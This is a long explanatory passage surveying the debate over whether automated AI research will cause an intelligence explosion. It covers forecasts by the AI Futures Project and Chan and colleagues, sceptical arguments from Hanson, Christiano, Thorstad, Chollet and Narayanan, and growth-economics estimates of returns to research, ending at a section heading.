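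Between those milestones, the speed depends heavily on what the forecasters call research taste, the ability to pick experiments worth running. Better taste gets more progress out of the same compute. Lifland's median guess is that the taste of a company's top researchers is four times as effective as that of its median researcher, so AI with taste well beyond the top human level could speed up research considerably without any extra chips.

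The group's August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), corrected an assumption that had made takeoff too fast. The earlier model let a new algorithm take effect as soon as someone found it. The new one simulates the leading company's training run, so an improvement takes effect only after the company has trained a model that uses it. The change lengthened the forecast takeoffs somewhat and made very fast ones less likely.

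The forecasters then adjusted the results by hand. Lifland shortened his takeoff because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Halstead also shortened his, by giving each simulation a maximum length drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, so that in half of the runs the takeoff can't last more than five years. But he also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs, in case the model leaves out steps in AI research that have to happen one after another. Most of his adjustments therefore concern whether the takeoff takes several months or several years, rather than hours or days.

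To estimate the starting date, the group's favourite method extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's median guesses in August were that coding was already going at twice normal speed, that the excess over normal speed would double every five months, and that the automated coder would arrive when coding reached 20 times normal speed. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. Halstead was more cautious, giving a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

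By November some of the same people expected it sooner, largely because METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had reported on how much AI was already speeding up work at Anthropic. Mother Jones, in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the intelligence explosion will happen "in 2027 after all". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagreed with the AI Futures Project's newest forecast. He put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under", and would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

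Paul Christiano has come to a similar view. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research. This is compatible with his older argument that AI would become somewhat useful before it became enormously useful, since companies have been selling weaker versions for years.

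### The September 2026 paper

The paper by Chan and colleagues probably has the widest support of any statement of this view. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

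They are most confident about automation, saying that AI is on track to do most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years. They tentatively extrapolate that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. They are more cautious about the explosion itself, concluding that there is a "coherent pathway" to one that fits the existing evidence, and that AI's productivity gains are not yet large enough to set it off but are probably getting close.

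Their calculation of the speed starts from an estimate that improvements in software double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Using published estimates of returns to research, they work out that after full automation each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. The first nine doublings would then take, in months:

4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5

The total is about 17 months. By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today, so progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

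Most of the acceleration comes near the end of the explosion's first 17 months. Those months contain nine doublings, which would take only 40 months at the present pace of software progress. If the same pattern continued, infinitely many further doublings would fit into the next seven weeks. The authors say that the formula breaks down well before that, since some problems have to be solved in order and hardware has a top speed. Training runs may break the pattern even sooner, because the ninth doubling takes about two weeks and no company can train a new frontier model that quickly by present methods.

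The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it assumes that full automation has no immediate effect on the pace of progress. The millions of new researchers start at the pace that thousands of people achieve today. If the pace instead jumped eightfold at once, which is the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range, the first doubling would take about 17 days. However, Davidson is an author of both papers, so they shouldn't count as independent findings.

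Chan and colleagues grade the evidence on each obstacle separately. They think diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion, but say that this rests on limited data and a simplified model. They call the evidence mixed on whether a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent one. Training data could hold back fields such as biology, where feedback from the real world is slow, more than it holds back AI research. They have only indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks would not prevent an explosion, and no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

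They also argue more simply that if today's AI researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower, progress would probably slow dramatically, so adding researchers should speed it up. The slowdown is hard to deny, but it doesn't follow that adding researchers would speed progress up by nearly as much. A laboratory that lost nine-tenths of its staff would leave chips idle, but if it had ten times as many staff, they would have to wait for chips to run their work.

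Although several authors work at AI companies, the figures supporting the case for acceleration come from published research, not the companies' own records. The authors ask governments to make companies disclose the missing data, including how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Olson (2026), *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, the Axios report on the paper, describes the possibility as far from certain, which fairly summarizes the authors' position.

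### What surveys of researchers have found

Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey to ask about this. A subset of them read an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster over less than five years. About half gave the argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct, and answers ranged from "quite unlikely" to "quite likely".

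The survey result is hard to compare with the forecasts above because its wording concerns technology in general, which depends on factories, clinical trials and field tests as well as on ideas. A researcher could therefore expect AI progress to become ten times faster and still reject the argument. The survey also took place before AI systems wrote most of the code at the companies that build them.

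For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were in universities, and the rest were at other companies or nonprofits. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, faster and better each time, until the process no longer needs people. The definition mentions exponential growth but sets no minimum speed, so it could include a ten-year takeoff.

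Twenty-three of the 25 researchers interviewed were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as though it would follow naturally from automating AI research, and 20 called this automation one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed widely about when an explosion would happen and how quickly. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers see the newest systems first, but they also have more reason to believe in what they are building, and the interviews don't show which explains the difference.

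These proportions are weak evidence of what AI researchers as a whole think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven agreed to take part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement and ten more through personal contacts and recommendations, so people who already took the idea seriously were much more likely to be in the sample.

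## The case for gradual progress or a stall

People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming disagree about what will happen instead. Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano expect AI to change the world enormously, but through many small improvements that many companies make and copy. The philosopher David Thorstad expects self-improvement to stall long before AI is vastly more intelligent than people. Either view could be right without the other, since a whole industry could share its improvements and keep accelerating, or a secretive project could pull far ahead of everyone and then stop improving.

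### Hanson's economy of small innovations

Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, about every thousand years once they took up farming, and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. He thought another change of that kind could cut the doubling time to weeks. But in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he objected to the idea that one small project could go from unremarkable to more powerful than the rest of the world within weeks.

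His reason was that ability usually comes from many small innovations. A car factory, for example, depends on thousands of improvements in steel, bearings, paint and accounting, and no car company made more than a fraction of them. If AI is like that, a project that tries to make every improvement itself will fall behind projects that buy and copy from each other, and they will also copy anything useful it finds. Somebody will be in the lead, but probably not by much or for long, just as Britain industrialised first but its neighbours soon had the same machines.

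A few deep insights could break this pattern if a single team found them all. Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research, imagined a series of twenty, each doubling a system's effectiveness and just enough to reveal the next. Together they would make the system about a million times as effective, but he thought even that was nowhere near enough for a small team to overtake the world. He had also seen no sign of such a series in AI research, where people mostly rearranged the same few designs in systems that contained little knowledge.

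His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory invented the computer mouse and in 1968 demonstrated it along with hypertext, on-screen editing and video conferencing. Engelbart's plan was explicitly recursive. His team would build tools that made it better at building tools. The tools were excellent and the rest of the world eventually adopted them, but the team never gained a large lead over everyone else.

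Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. The mouse let people move text around faster but didn't change the brains that decided what to build. He objected to Hanson's growth figures for the same reason. Human brains barely changed between the first farms and the first factories, so the figures can't show what happens when the inventor improves along with the inventions. He preferred the example of early humans, who advanced far beyond the other apes. Chimpanzees couldn't buy or copy language.

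Yudkowsky also doubted that AI projects could share much, because a skill learned by one AI might be useless to an AI with a different design. Hanson answered that Yudkowsky was relying on concepts he had invented himself, such as "optimisation power", which nobody had tested on other cases, while economists had tested theirs on centuries of growth. That objection is fair, but employers in those centuries could not copy their workers, as they could with AI.

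Events since 2008 have supported Hanson on some points more than on others. He admired Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and expected that kind of accumulated content to matter more than clever design. Fairly simple neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text did far better than Cyc, which fits Yudkowsky's view, but the knowledge in that text came from millions of people, which fits Hanson's. Hanson's view of how quickly improvements spread looks clearly better so far. No basement project leads the field, and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026 that adversaries, especially other states, can match the leading AI systems within months.

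But a lot of that spreading happened because researchers published papers and changed employers. AI systems doing research would do neither unless their company wanted them to. A company whose AI systems made most of its discoveries could therefore keep those discoveries secret much more easily.

### Christiano's slightly worse predecessor

Christiano argues for a gradual takeoff on the grounds that many people want AI that does valuable work, and they will use clumsy or expensive versions if those are all they can get. Before anyone builds a system that transforms the world, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one that has already transformed the world slightly less. This argument doesn't require a theory of how innovations spread between companies.

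The same goes for self-improvement. By the time an AI can run a research laboratory, slightly weaker ones will have been helping to run laboratories for a while. If that AI tried to design better chips for itself, engineers would already have been using its predecessors to do that. The field would be moving fast, and the easiest improvements would already have been made.

His test for this is whether world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles in one year. Suppose output is 100 today. It would pass the test if it reached 200 after four years and 400 after the fifth. It would fail if it grew at its usual 3% or so to about 113 after four years, then jumped to 225 in the fifth.

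Christiano called a takeoff "slow" if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins, and the label has confused people ever since. World output now takes more than 20 years to double. Doubling it in four would require the whole world to grow about twice as fast as China averaged during its boom. A slow takeoff could also take as little as five years to go from ordinary growth to the end of the first one-year doubling. If a government took two years to notice the change and two more to pass a law, it would have one year left before that doubling ended.

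A slow takeoff in this sense brings large changes sooner than a fast one, because AI can transform the economy before it can take over research. In a fast takeoff, the world looks fairly ordinary until shortly before superintelligence arrives.

Yudkowsky objected in a 2021 exchange with Christiano that economic output is a poor measure of takeoff speed. Regulation could keep AI out of large industries, such as housing and medicine, while the systems themselves kept getting more powerful, so that output barely grew before a superintelligence appeared. This objection weakens the test more than the argument for gradual progress, because progress in the laboratory could be smooth in that world, with each system only slightly better than the last, and the takeoff would still count as fast under the test.

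The two also recorded the probability they gave to an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores. Since Yudkowsky had given the outcome at least twice the probability, this is modest evidence for his view of AI progress. But Google DeepMind had reported a silver-medal score a year earlier, so the slightly worse predecessor did exist, and progress was faster than Christiano expected but no less continuous.

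### Thorstad's five objections

Hanson and Christiano both allow that growth could keep accelerating, but Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that it probably won't. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and disputes the claim that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeded ours by orders of magnitude. Many things grow explosively only for a while. In 1960, a well-known model implied that the human population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100. So proponents must show that AI progress will keep accelerating, not only that it is accelerating now.

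Thorstad first argues that a long run of accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence, not just a demonstration that such growth is possible. This seems reasonable, but how extraordinary the claim is depends on the size of the explosion. Thorstad has in mind machines that exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice, whereas Davidson and Houlden forecast several years of AI progress in one year, which is a much weaker claim. Hanson's figures also make acceleration look less strange, since they show that economic growth has twice sped up more than fiftyfold.

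The second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problems themselves. That is true, but progress can stay steady if research effort keeps growing. In Thorstad's own example, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, yet chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years because companies put in so much more labour and money. In a software intelligence explosion, the discoveries themselves would supply the extra labour. The outcome depends on whether that labour would grow faster than the difficulty, and Thorstad doesn't compare the two rates.

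Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks rests on simple arithmetic. If a job takes ten hours and AI eliminates nine of them, the job goes only ten times as fast. Some parts of improving AI, such as mining materials and building factories, will surely be hard to speed up. Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion, but his arithmetic only shows that it would cap the speed. A cap of ten times the present rate would still allow a decade of progress in a year, and progress would halt only if the remaining hour kept getting longer.

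Physical limits will eventually stop growth, but people disagree about how much room remains. Engineers have already shrunk transistors to about ten times the diameter of a typical atom, and few people think they can keep shrinking them for long. But a software intelligence explosion would use existing chips, so the limit on transistor size is weak evidence about how much room it would have. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, so at least one design for general intelligence uses far less power than a data centre.

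One of Thorstad's objections is that large increases in computing power produce only small gains in intelligence. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In every case, exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. If intelligence in general follows this pattern, it would grow exponentially only if computing power grew faster than exponentially.

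The strength of this objection depends on the scale used to measure progress, since linear progress in Elo points is exponential progress in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure that grows exponentially. The efficiency of AI software is one, since Chan and colleagues estimate that it doubles about every 4.5 months. A labour explosion requires only growth in efficiency, not in intelligence. The objection is much more damaging to Chalmers's argument, which requires intelligence itself to rise by a constant proportion in every generation.

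### His case against Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers's argument depends on the proportionality thesis, and Thorstad finds only one piece of evidence for it in Chalmers's paper. Chalmers says Turing differed from an average person by a relatively small amount in design ability, yet designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that the thesis would hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

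Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with the ability to design things. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers. Chalmers allows that his argument could be about design ability alone, but Thorstad points out that the example then works only if Turing's machines had some design ability, which is doubtful, and if the gap between Turing and an average person was small. Turing's achievements suggest that it was large. A defender would do better with Yudkowsky's inference from hominid brains, which covers millions of years instead of one career and which Thorstad's paper doesn't discuss.

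Thorstad thinks most of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance describe ordinary improvements. An AI could learn a lot from the whole Library of Congress, for instance, but humanity already has the Library of Congress and hasn't become superintelligent. Other reasons, such as the idea that a single insight is missing, restate the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it.

Bostrom also has a historical argument. He supposes that a system's capability doubles every 18 months while people put in constant effort, a rate roughly in line with Moore's law (the long-running trend in chip capacity) combined with better software. If constant effort produces ever larger gains, then recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, must be falling in inverse proportion to its capability. Once the AI supplies the effort itself, capability in this model reaches infinity in a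 finite time. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law rose enormously and that chip capacity isn't intelligence.

The rise in effort matters much less than he suggests. Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one unit of capability, whereas the eighteenfold figure is for the effort needed to double it. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies chip capacity by about three million, so the capacity added each year also grew about three-million-fold. If adding that much more each year took eighteen times the effort, the effort per unit of added capacity fell about 165,000-fold. Bostrom's relation still gives singular growth, only slightly less extreme.

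So the criticism rests almost entirely on Thorstad's other reply. If intelligence rose linearly while chip capacity multiplied, each additional unit of intelligence took eighteen times as much effort at the end as at the beginning, and recalcitrance was rising. The same history supports either conclusion, depending on how intelligence relates to hardware, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence for checking that relationship.

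Even if Thorstad is right, an explosion on the scale described in the previous section could still happen. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Ten years of AI progress in one year could well be a jump of that size.

More recent sceptics try to measure the feedback loop instead of arguing from other industries. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, an essay by the economics blogger Noah Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from a model of research spending. A stall in this sense could still allow rapid progress. Naam expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of almost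 any other technology, and warns that forecasters, possibly including him, have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### Chollet on brains and their surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, argued in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, that a better brain does little good by itself. Intelligence develops in a particular body and culture, and a person who grew up without language or other people would not become a scientist, however good their brain. Most of what people can do depends on books, tools, institutions and other people. In his view, no single human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than its own, so there is no reason to expect an AI to do it alone. He added that civilisation as a whole does improve itself, but has done so for a long time without an intelligence explosion.

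Yudkowsky replied that surroundings can't be the whole explanation, because a chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't become a scientist. An AI could also read the same books people do.

Language models have since made Chollet's premise about culture more plausible and his conclusion less so. They get much of their ability from human writing, so culture matters about as much as he said. But a model can absorb a large part of the world's written culture in a few months of training, and a company can then copy the model as often as it likes. An automated laboratory would also have something like a culture of its own, rather than being a lone brain, because its millions of AI researchers would read each other's results and build tools for each other.

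The part of Chollet's argument that survives is that an AI's environment has to keep supplying new problems and accurate feedback. In programming and mathematics, this can happen inside a computer, because a test or a proof checker shows whether an answer is right. To get better at medicine or management, an AI would eventually have to try things in the world and wait for the results.

### AI as a normal technology

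Narayanan and Kapoor, of Princeton, make this waiting central to their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects arrive as fast as people and organisations learn to use it. Those effects can still be large, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

Narayanan gave the fullest recent version of this argument in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* He divides the process into four stages: better AI methods, products that use them, early adoption, and adaptation, in which organisations reorganise around the technology. Adaptation is by far the slowest. When factories first got electricity, their owners replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor, kept the old belts and gears, and gained little. The large gains came about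 40 years later, after owners had learned to put power wherever they needed it and reorganised the factory around the assembly line. Narayanan expects adaptation to AI to take decades too, and says it has hardly begun even in software engineering.

His figures from software help to explain why. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build, testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, the job would go only 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan's team also measured how reliable AI agents are, for example whether they succeed at the same task every time. Over about two years, the agents' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

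His position on recursive self-improvement has become more cautious. The technology publisher O'Reilly had earlier quoted him as saying that its arrival would be no exception to the usual slow pattern. In the 2026 talk he defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example of what could cause one. He also said that companies might achieve it in the laboratory, but he doesn't think superintelligence or mass unemployment would automatically follow. A new medicine, for example, would still need clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years.

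So the view is mostly that AI won't affect society rapidly, not that its capabilities won't rise rapidly. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog essay, draws the same distinction between faster-improving models and faster economic change. Narayanan also makes some claims about capability. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra discuss his idea that the outside world limits AI development itself. Self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to learn from failures in real conditions, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

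He also expects self-improvement to help mainly where a computer can check the result. Speed and efficiency might improve greatly, he says, but creativity might not, because nobody knows how to test it properly. This concedes part of the case for a software intelligence explosion, which needs faster and cheaper copies to enlarge the AI workforce. But if the copies' judgement didn't improve too, the company would have millions of researchers no better at choosing experiments than the first one.

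The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is closer to mathematics than Narayanan allows. According to Smith's essay, Patel expects AI to find a great many easy improvements by combining enormous persistence with superhuman ability. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) predicts superintelligence by 2030 but agrees that current models' weak ability to learn has limited their productivity.

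The lessons from electricity also apply less well inside an AI company than outside it. A hospital has to buy an AI product, satisfy regulators and retrain its staff. An AI company can use its own model on the day it finishes training, and the people who must adapt are the ones who built it. Slow adoption could therefore delay AI's effects on hospitals for decades without slowing the AI company much. It also wouldn't delay every effect on society. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it, so they argue for stronger defences across society.

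Narayanan responds that people will remain a bottleneck even in the laboratory. Commenting on Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI has automated, he predicted that automating every task would still not cause a sudden change. People can hand a task to an AI once they understand it well enough to specify it, but somebody still has to do the essential work between those tasks that nobody has managed to specify.

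He welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps people in control, and he suggests that governments regulate fully closed loops of self-improvement, which would not have it. That suggestion makes sense only if a company could close the loop. If so, the bottleneck is partly a choice, and a company losing a race might choose to remove it.

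## Do returns to research outrun the growing difficulty of new ideas?

Automated AI research would speed up only if better software added research labour faster than new ideas became harder to find. Thorstad didn't compare the two rates, but growth economists have an equation for doing so.

### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software as well:

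growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

- A is the level of technology, which for AI software means its efficiency.
- I is the research effort under way at a given moment, such as the number of researchers at work.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many, because people duplicate each other's work.
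- β (beta) measures how much harder ideas get as technology advances. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. If β is 0, ideas never get harder.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. It has no effect on whether progress speeds up.

The returns parameter, r, is λ divided by β. If research effort has grown at a steady rate for long enough, technology grows r times as fast as effort does. With r at 0.5 and a workforce growing 10% a year, technology keeps growing 5% a year, even though each advance is harder than the one before. That rate falls only if the workforce starts growing more slowly.

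### What changes when AI does the research

In ordinary research, better technology has little direct effect on the number of researchers. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The number of AI researchers the company can run then rises in proportion to the software's efficiency, so I is proportional to A. Putting this into the equation gives:

growth rate of A = a constant × A^(λ − β)

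When λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as the software improves. When λ is smaller, r is below 1 and the growth rate falls. When r is exactly 1, progress is exponential.

The reason is easier to see if λ is 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much research, which twice as many researchers finish in 0.71 of the time. If r is 0.7, it takes 2.69 times as much research and 1.35 times as long.

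If the first doubling takes a year, the next few look like this:

| r | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 12, 16.2, 21.7, 29.3, 39.4 | 119 months |

If the top row continued forever, every later doubling would be over before month 41, which is singular growth.

A lower λ makes both the acceleration and the slowdown gentler, but the dividing line between them stays at r = 1. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 changes this multiplier from 0.71 to 0.84 when r is 2, and from 1.35 to 1.16 when r is 0.7. Two forecasters who agree on r but not on λ can therefore disagree widely about how soon an explosion becomes dramatic.

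Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. Suppose the arrival of millions of AI researchers cut the time for the first doubling of efficiency from 12 months to one. With r at 0.7 and λ at 1, each doubling would take longer than the one before, but the ninth would still take less than 11 months. The first nine doublings would multiply efficiency 512-fold in 39 months, compared with nine years at the old pace.

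All of this assumes that extra researchers can make up for a fixed supply of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if they can't, r can be above 1 without an explosion.

### Estimates from the wider economy

The best-known estimate comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. They compared American research effort with total factor productivity, the part of economic output that extra workers and capital don't explain. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew 1.41% a year while research effort grew 5.15% a year. Dividing productivity growth by growth in research effort gives an r of about 0.27. Bloom's central estimate was about 0.32, and Erdil and colleagues got 0.25 when they refitted the data with a model that allows for random fluctuations.

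If AI software behaved like the American economy, automated research would slow sharply almost immediately. With r at 0.25 and λ at 1, each doubling would take eight times as long as the last.

But the data don't justify much confidence in these figures. Bloom and his co-authors estimated the number of researchers, rather than counting them directly, by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of higher education. The two series also rose together so steadily that λ is very hard to separate from β. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, for this purpose, 67 years of data contain about as much information as three independent observations.

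When they refitted their model to 100 resampled versions of the data, six gave a negative λ, which would mean that hiring more researchers slows progress. They conclude that the data are only weak evidence that this measure of research effort affected productivity at all. Anyone who already believes that research drives productivity can still use the estimate of r.

Computer chips give a very different result. In Thorstad's semiconductor example, chip capacity doubled about every two years while research effort rose eighteenfold over 43 years. Those are growth rates of about 35% and 7% a year, compounded continuously, so r is about 5. It was far above 1 even though ideas for better chips were getting much harder to find. If ideas are getting harder to find, β is above zero, but that alone doesn't rule out an explosion.

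### Estimates for software

Software is a better comparison, because people can measure its efficiency fairly directly. Erdil and colleagues studied the progress of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They converted its Elo rating into efficiency by treating a gain of about 99 points as a halving of the computing power it needs. Progress was uneven, with a jump in 2020 when Stockfish began using neural networks.

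*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, puts their results at an r of about 1.25 across several kinds of software, including computer chess and computer vision. That is above the threshold, but not by much. *GATE* also sets λ at 0.4, which would make any acceleration very gradual. Each doubling would take about 95% as long as the last, so the doubling time would halve after 12 or 13 doublings. With the same r and a λ of 1, it would halve after five.

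For AI itself, Davidson and Houlden's simulations used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2 on a logarithmic scale. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, which corresponds to an r of about 1.7 if λ is 1. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the historical evidence in Erdil's paper and in Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 review of the question for Forethought suggests that software progress would slow if research effort stayed constant. An explosion therefore needs AI to supply the extra effort.

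These estimates depend heavily on who counts as a researcher. Suppose AI software becomes three times as efficient in a year. Counting only the staff of a few leading companies, whose number also triples, gives an r of 1. Counting the whole field, which grows by half, gives an r of 2.7. Erdil and colleagues warn that this choice matters most in young fields, where a small group at the frontier can grow much faster than the field around it.

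Another important problem is that existing estimates use training efficiency, the compute it takes to produce a model of a given quality, while the size of an AI workforce depends on inference efficiency, the compute it takes to run the model. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how similar the returns are under the two measures, and that a proper estimate would combine them.

They also point out that compute for AI grew rapidly throughout the period the estimates cover. Some of the apparent software progress may have come from larger experiments, or from methods that work only at large scale. Those gains would shrink on a fixed stock of chips, so r would be lower than the historical figure.

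The simple model also errs in the other direction, because it ignores gains in each AI researcher's ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore uses separate returns for cheaper AI and more capable AI. It also reserves the term "software intelligence explosion" for an acceleration that continues as software improves, rather than a temporary burst. No estimate of r from past data can show that an acceleration would continue, because r could fall as researchers use up the available ideas.

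The best available estimates for software fall mostly between 1 and 2, and each of these problems could plausibly change an estimate by more than its distance from 1. The estimates are much more favourable to an explosion than the evidence from the wider economy, but they are a weak basis for confidence either way.

### Ord's result on generation time

The table of doublings assumes that AI researchers benefit from each improvement as soon as they make it, but real feedback has delays. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the sound gets louder in steps, one for each trip around the circuit. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, which is short enough for a smooth curve to describe the result well enough. In AI research, a step can last for months, so a smooth curve may be less accurate.

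The philosopher Toby Ord works out what these steps do to the mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In the smooth version, any r above 1 produces singular growth. Ord proves that with steps, singular growth requires two things:

1. The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit before some date.
2. The gains from those generations must add up without limit.

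If each generation takes the same amount of time, the first condition fails. Only a finite number of generations can finish by any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite no matter how large the gains are.

Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example. Infinitely many generations then finish within 24 months, so capability grows without limit in that time even if each generation adds the same small amount. If every generation instead takes three months, only eight finish in 24 months. Capability grows 256-fold if each generation doubles it. If each generation squared it, capability would be astronomically large but still finite.

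Growth that heads toward a singularity can be slower than growth at a steady pace for most of the time before it. Suppose one loop's first generation takes 12 months and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, so that infinitely many generations would fit into 24 months. After 21 months, this halving loop has completed three generations, while a loop with fixed three-month generations has completed seven. If both loops gain the same amount per generation, the halving loop takes the lead only about three days before the end of the 24 months, and something would probably stop its generation time from shrinking before then. Most people would care much more about having three-month generations from the start.

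The generation time also has to fall quickly enough. If each generation takes 12 months divided by its place in the sequence (12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on), the times shrink towards zero but their total has no limit, so there is no singular growth in that case either.

Software efficiency can double in less time than it takes AI researchers to complete one loop of building better software and benefiting from it. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. A three-month loop could match that pace if each generation made the software 64 times as efficient, which is six doublings. But the AI researchers would have to find all six without the benefit of the new software. A short doubling time therefore requires either a fast loop or very large gains from each loop, and larger gains get harder to achieve as ideas run out.

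Ord thinks generation times are very likely to reach a minimum, because the quickest changes, such as redesigning a harness, soon stop helping if the model stays the same. He finds it quite plausible that growth would speed up as AI replaced people in the loop, settle into a much faster exponential once the loop could get no shorter, and finally level off.

His result makes singular growth considerably less likely, but it has little bearing on a months-long takeoff, which needs only a large speed-up.

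It also limits what anyone could learn by watching progress from outside. If a measure of AI capability grew 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that, many people would take it as the start of a singular curve. Ord points out that the same pattern can continue forever and stay finite at every date. He treats an r above 1 over some range as evidence for an explosion, but only limited evidence, since the outcome depends on what happens beyond that range. (Ord writes r for λ − β + 1, the power to which he raises A. It differs from λ/β but passes 1 at the same point.)

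### Whether the loop sustains itself today

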